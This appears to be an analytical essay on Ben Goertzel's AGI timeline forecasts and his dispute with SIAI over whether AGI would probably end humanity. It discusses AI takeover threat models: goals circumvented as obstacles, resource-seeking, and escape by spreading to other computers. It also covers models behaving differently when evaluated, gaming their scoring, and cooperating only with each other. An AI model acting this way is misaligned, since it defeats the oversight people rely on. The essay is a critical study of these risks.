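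The test closest to a toddler's exploration is probably ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI is put in unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. This performance is roughly what Goertzel wanted from a character in a virtual preschool, though it came years late and from a different kind of system. The gap between the two scores also lends some support to his view that memory matters a great deal.

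Goertzel's most successful forecast was about AI scientists. In January 2026, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) predicted that AI would contribute to longstanding open problems that year, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems. In September, OpenAI disclosed a computer-checked proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. This forecast was much better than the Harvard one, as it had a clear subject and a deadline, and it came true in under nine months.

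Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof quickly. The AI scientist in the Harvard talk was a biologist who operated instruments, and biology involves slow experiments. A narrow version already existed before the talk. By 2009 the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system built by Ross King's group, was proposing hypotheses about yeast genes and testing them itself. So Goertzel needed to specify how general his AI scientist would be.

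The same problem affects any date for AGI. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang made the announcement after the release of Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said he thought AGI was here. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, pointed out that neither man had given a definition or test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. If Huang is right, AGI arrived ten years after Goertzel's 2016 deadline and three years before Kurzweil's date of 2029.

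### Goertzel's current forecast

Goertzel's recent dates have mostly stayed close to Kurzweil's. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* reports that at a 2024 summit in Panama, Goertzel thought 2029 or 2030 most likely, with a chance of 2027. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, from September 2025, he expected AGI in roughly 2029, "possibly even a little sooner". He was less definite on stage in Istanbul the next month, giving a range of two to fifteen years and calling the upper end pessimistic, according to Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025).

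In 2026 some of Goertzel's forecasts moved a little earlier. The January article gives 2027–28 as his best guess. In about May, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that human-level AGI could come in 12 to 18 months (about May to November 2027), but "could easily be 36-48 months instead". That post was an appeal for partners and investors in a new organisation, so he had a reason to emphasise the early date. In the debate with Shapira he kept to 2029, with a range from 2027 to 2032.

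Goertzel has been more consistent about the route to AGI. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, will be a component of AGI but not its centre. His main argument is that companies train a model and then freeze it, because further training tends to overwrite what it already knows, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. He regards the external memories that companies attach to their models as a workaround that is useful for products but not a path to AGI. If a language model with a good memory and a proof checker reaches human level, he and its makers could end up disagreeing only about whether to call it the kind of combination he predicted or an improved language model.

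In his May post, he also argued that returns from scaling had flattened. Later evidence suggests that progress as a whole has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had underestimated it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

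All the forecasters on that update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Goertzel's range overlaps with this, but his central date of 2029 is now the more cautious one. His early date depended on people trying hard enough, while the AI Futures Project's depends on nobody deliberately slowing down.

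## Why did Goertzel reject the claim that AGI would probably end humanity?

Goertzel closed his Harvard talk in June 2010 by calling superhuman AI scary but not bad, and left the ethics for another talk. He assured a heckler that we would still be part of the machines. According to a critical eyewitness report in The New Atlantis, someone else then called out, "What you mean 'we,' human?" The line adapts an old joke in which the Lone Ranger's companion Tonto deserts him as enemies close in. The question was fair, because merging with the machines might save the people who merged but would not help those who refused or never got the chance.

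No surviving record shows Goertzel answering this claim on stage. He made his full argument in a blog post at the end of that October, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the IEET carried. The Scary Idea was his name for SIAI's claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end humanity. He wrote the post because readers of his blog had been telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everyone. In it, he said he would like to become a "transhuman superbeing", but that people who preferred to stay human should be able to.

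### The case SIAI made

Goertzel complained that he had at least skimmed everything on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known theorist, and had found no clear argument for the Scary Idea. Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, later gave him one in a written exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). His argument runs roughly as follows. An intelligent system makes plans to reach its goal instead of following fixed rules. Some things help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping the goal unchanged. If the builders add rules against pursuing these, a superhuman system will treat the rules as obstacles and look for ways around them. Humans want something complex that they cannot yet state exactly, so the goal they install will almost certainly differ from what they want.

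Muehlhauser's example was a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics at the time. The machine could harm people without hating them, because they would have no place in its goal and would be using matter and energy that it could use.

Goertzel's own reconstruction, in the 2010 post, had four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would rarely be friendly to humans.
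- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for human values.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff from a design not proven friendly would probably produce an AGI that did not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he doubted the premises. Even if each premise is probably true, the chance that all of them are true can be low. If there is a 70% chance of a hard takeoff and a 70% chance that it would be fatal, the chance of both is only 49%. To justify its near-certainty, SIAI would need much higher probabilities, or other routes to disaster that do not involve a hard takeoff.

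### Random minds and stupid goals

Goertzel thought the claim about random minds was plausible but irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build such a mind. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he recalls arguing this with SIAI's Anna Salamon, who gave a guest lecture in 2010 in a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity, and gave the random-mind argument as her reason. He replied that he meant to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human architecture, then raise it carefully. She then argued only that the risk was not zero and that, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry.

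He was right about random minds, but a design can miss its target without being random. The risk depends on how many of the designs that people might actually build would turn out badly. On this question, the two sides disagreed about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel thought it didn't matter what was possible in principle. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, that in the real world certain levels of intelligence tend to come with certain kinds of goal. He thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to want to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, because that was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

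Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean here, since a machine with the goal of making Mickey Mouses would have a good reason to keep it: dropping it would mean fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel answered that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would run partly on processes without explicit goals, and its goals would drift away from silly ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. He also gave no reason to expect the drift to favour kindness, though a mind that could drift away from Mickey Mouse could also drift away from compassion.

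One such reason came up in a 2010 discussion of the post on LessWrong, where many of SIAI's supporters wrote. A commenter argued that a very intelligent machine would see the benefits of long-term cooperation with humans. Another cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with others. The reply was that this principle compares trading with people to ignoring them. If an AI gains 10 units a year by trading with a town and nothing by leaving it alone, it should trade. But if it could gain 50 by filling the town's land with computers, it would do better without the town. A superintelligence might have that option, which human societies seldom have with their trading partners.

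### Fragile values and sudden takeoffs

Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, because they had taken many forms over the centuries and would go on changing. A LessWrong commenter thought he had misread the claim. In the commenter's view, the difficulty was getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, and most AGI programmers underestimated it. Goertzel's post partly supports this, because he describes human values as nebulous, always shifting, and known more through empathy and experience than through explicit statements. The historical changes he cited all occurred in human brains with much the same basic drives, so they are poor evidence about a mind without those drives.

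Goertzel's view of hard takeoff was closer to SIAI's. He thought one was possible but could not estimate the odds, and he thought it very unlikely before an AGI had plainly shown the intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual, which would leave time to study less capable systems. He later thought an AGI would become significantly superhuman within a year of reaching human level, which would leave much less time after that point.

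Goertzel said he had no strong sense of the odds that a takeoff from an unproven design would be fatal. They would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to identify by experiment. His critics on LessWrong compared starting such a takeoff to releasing untested software. Programs nearly always have bugs in their untested parts, and nobody can safely test a takeoff. Others replied that a developer could proceed in stages and let the machine help to repair itself. That might work for many faults, but one commenter pointed out that a machine would not try to fix a bug in its own goals.

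### Who has to prove what?

Goertzel objected most strongly to the confidence of the claim, writing that showing something terrible is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. Muehlhauser largely conceded this in March 2012. He said that the Scary Idea was a common view at SIAI, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which he had written with Salamon, claimed only that an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence *could* destroy everything people value, a claim Goertzel found almost obvious.

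This refuted the claim of near-certain doom. But Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive to humanity, and that bar is far too high. He observed that in a democracy a rough intuition is enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. Societies do usually behave this way, and it often makes sense because most failed projects mainly hurt the people who chose them, but an AGI that killed everyone would hurt billions of people who had no say.

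Goertzel replied that delaying AGI would also cause deaths. Someone who held back a beneficial AGI because of speculative fears, he wrote, would be "killing my grandma". He gave no figures, but a LessWrong commenter put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, and there were just under seven billion people in 2010. If AGI ended all death as soon as it arrived, an assumption generous to Goertzel, about 0.8% of the people alive would die during a year's delay. A delay of that length would still save more of them than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, and counting future generations would lower the threshold further. Salamon's "better safe than sorry", which Goertzel dismissed as a platitude, was therefore a better argument than the one about random minds.

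The claim that AGI would probably end humanity still needs evidence. A LessWrong commenter warned that if uncertainty alone were enough, people would have to spend everything on guarding against murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners. The arguments about goals and planning give more reason to worry about AGI than about vacuum cleaners, but they don't establish how likely AGI is to end humanity. The two sides also disagreed about where to start. One reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued that SIAI had made a mistake by naming and defending the orthogonality thesis, when the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claimed that we can infer something about a mind's goals from its great intelligence. Another answered that evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems, and that arbitrary goals tend not to evolve.

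The case for delaying AGI also depends on delay reducing the risk. Goertzel thought AGI might be humanity's best protection against other dangerous technologies, and that people would not voluntarily stop developing AGI or the others. If he was right, a careful team that paused would let a careless one build AGI first.

### Why not prove it safe first?

SIAI's answer was Friendly AI, an AI designed so that its goals reliably stay good for humans. In the 2010 post, Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a design friendly in advance. He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, while a real machine obeys physical laws that scientists may have to revise. The proof would also need an exact definition of "safe", which he did not think anyone could supply. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should work out what humanity's wishes would become under ideal reflection. Goertzel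 called this a great science-fiction idea but incredibly infeasible.

Even with a definition, the problem of an AI that rewrites itself remained. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals through repeated rewrites, and he thought it was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything SIAI had published. But GOLEM needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

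These are good reasons to doubt that a complete proof is possible, but they do not make an unproven AGI any safer. One LessWrong commenter agreed that a full proof was out of reach, and said it would be as likely to contain bugs as the program itself. He still wanted developers to work towards one, because there are many options between a formal proof and hoping for the best. Another thought the danger was greatest at both extremes, since too little rigour leads to disaster and too much lets a less careful project win.

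### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel instead proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory, and humanity would then decide together what to do. It might build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny", a system that would watch over humanity and stop AGI or other technologies from going wrong.

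The pause is hard to reconcile with his belief that nobody would voluntarily stop. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that building a Nanny would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically changed itself, which is much of the problem that Friendly AI was meant to solve. Goertzel thought a Nanny could be much smarter than humans without being built to radically modify itself. Muehlhauser doubted that it would stay that way, because an advanced AI would try to improve itself to serve its goals better.

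Goertzel agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he never claimed that his own route was safe. He worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff. He thought such people might also rush to build a superhuman AGI that caused harm of its own accord. By 2026 his greatest fear was the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when rival governments might race to upgrade their machines. When Shapira asked him for the probability of doom, he offered "π percent" but said there was no rational way to estimate it.

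### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for doom in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Their reason is that engineers train a neural network rather than write its goals by hand, so they cannot ensure that it will have the goals they intended. That September, Goertzel replied that the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader commented that this was not quite the book's claim, which depends on the techniques used. Goertzel could have used this point in his favour, because Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, is not simply a trained network. But his team's latest agents include a large language model, so the book's concern applies to at least part of them.

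Goertzel's evidence was that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that companies can influence how language models behave by training them. The comparison between mammals and reptiles is weak because mammals also care for their young, which could explain their compassion regardless of their intelligence. Training does show that people can shape a model's behaviour, but the same methods could also make it behave badly.

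He also argued that development by thousands of independent groups would be safer than control by a few companies or governments. That would make it harder for one ruler to own the only AGI. But a LessWrong commenter had pointed out in 2010 that if several AIs are improving themselves at once, the least cautious one wins. Sharing the code widely could increase the number of AIs competing in this way.

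In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel said a superintelligence might well converge on compassion even if it started out nasty. He had tried to convince himself that it would, but had not "quite managed to yet". He therefore wanted compassion among an AGI's top-level goals from the start, followed by a good upbringing, and said that raising a kind child was "not that hard". He accepted that children have a built-in capacity for compassion. The comparison is weakest here, because his design would have to supply what evolution gives a child. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether evolution prepares children to treat reward and punishment as moral lessons, while an AI might learn only how to avoid getting caught. Yudkowsky begins his reply by agreeing that everything Alexander has named goes wrong.

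Goertzel's own experiments show both the value and the limits of learning by trial. His team's agents can rewrite their own code, and they have sometimes misunderstood their users or disabled themselves. The team responded by having each agent test changes on a copy of itself first. In *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, a livestream recorded after the debate, Shapira asks whether people will always be able to stop a failing system and fix it. A broken copy is easy to discard, but it might not be if it has spread to other computers.

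### What experiments can show

Researchers now have early systems of the kind Goertzel wanted to study, though mostly not of his design. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most encouraging result. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This supports Goertzel's belief that experiments can make AI better behaved and that early AIs can help. But the agents worked on failures they could measure, and a more capable model might deceive people in ways that no existing test detects.

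Language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently otherwise, which also makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, the usual statistical bound puts its failure rate below about 0.3%, but only in conditions like those of the trials.

AI systems also exploit flaws in how people score them, collecting points without doing the intended task. When people notice, they can correct the scoring and learn from the mistake, as Goertzel's programme requires. An unnoticed flaw is more dangerous because the high score looks like success. Testing one system also cannot show how a group of them would behave together. Goertzel told Shapira that superintelligences would probably cooperate because cooperation solves more problems than conflict, but that would not help people if the machines cooperated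 only with each other.

Experiments of this kind depend on systems that people can still examine and shut down. Researchers can use them to find faults that might get worse as a system becomes more capable, and to test which remedies work now, but not to learn whether those remedies would survive after a system had repeatedly rewritten itself. Goertzel told Shapira that he had a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable, well-designed AGI would probably keep its compassionate goals through such changes. He had no comparable argument for the stage at which his plan would have to begin, when an AGI had only just reached human level and would be less able to predict the effects of changing itself.
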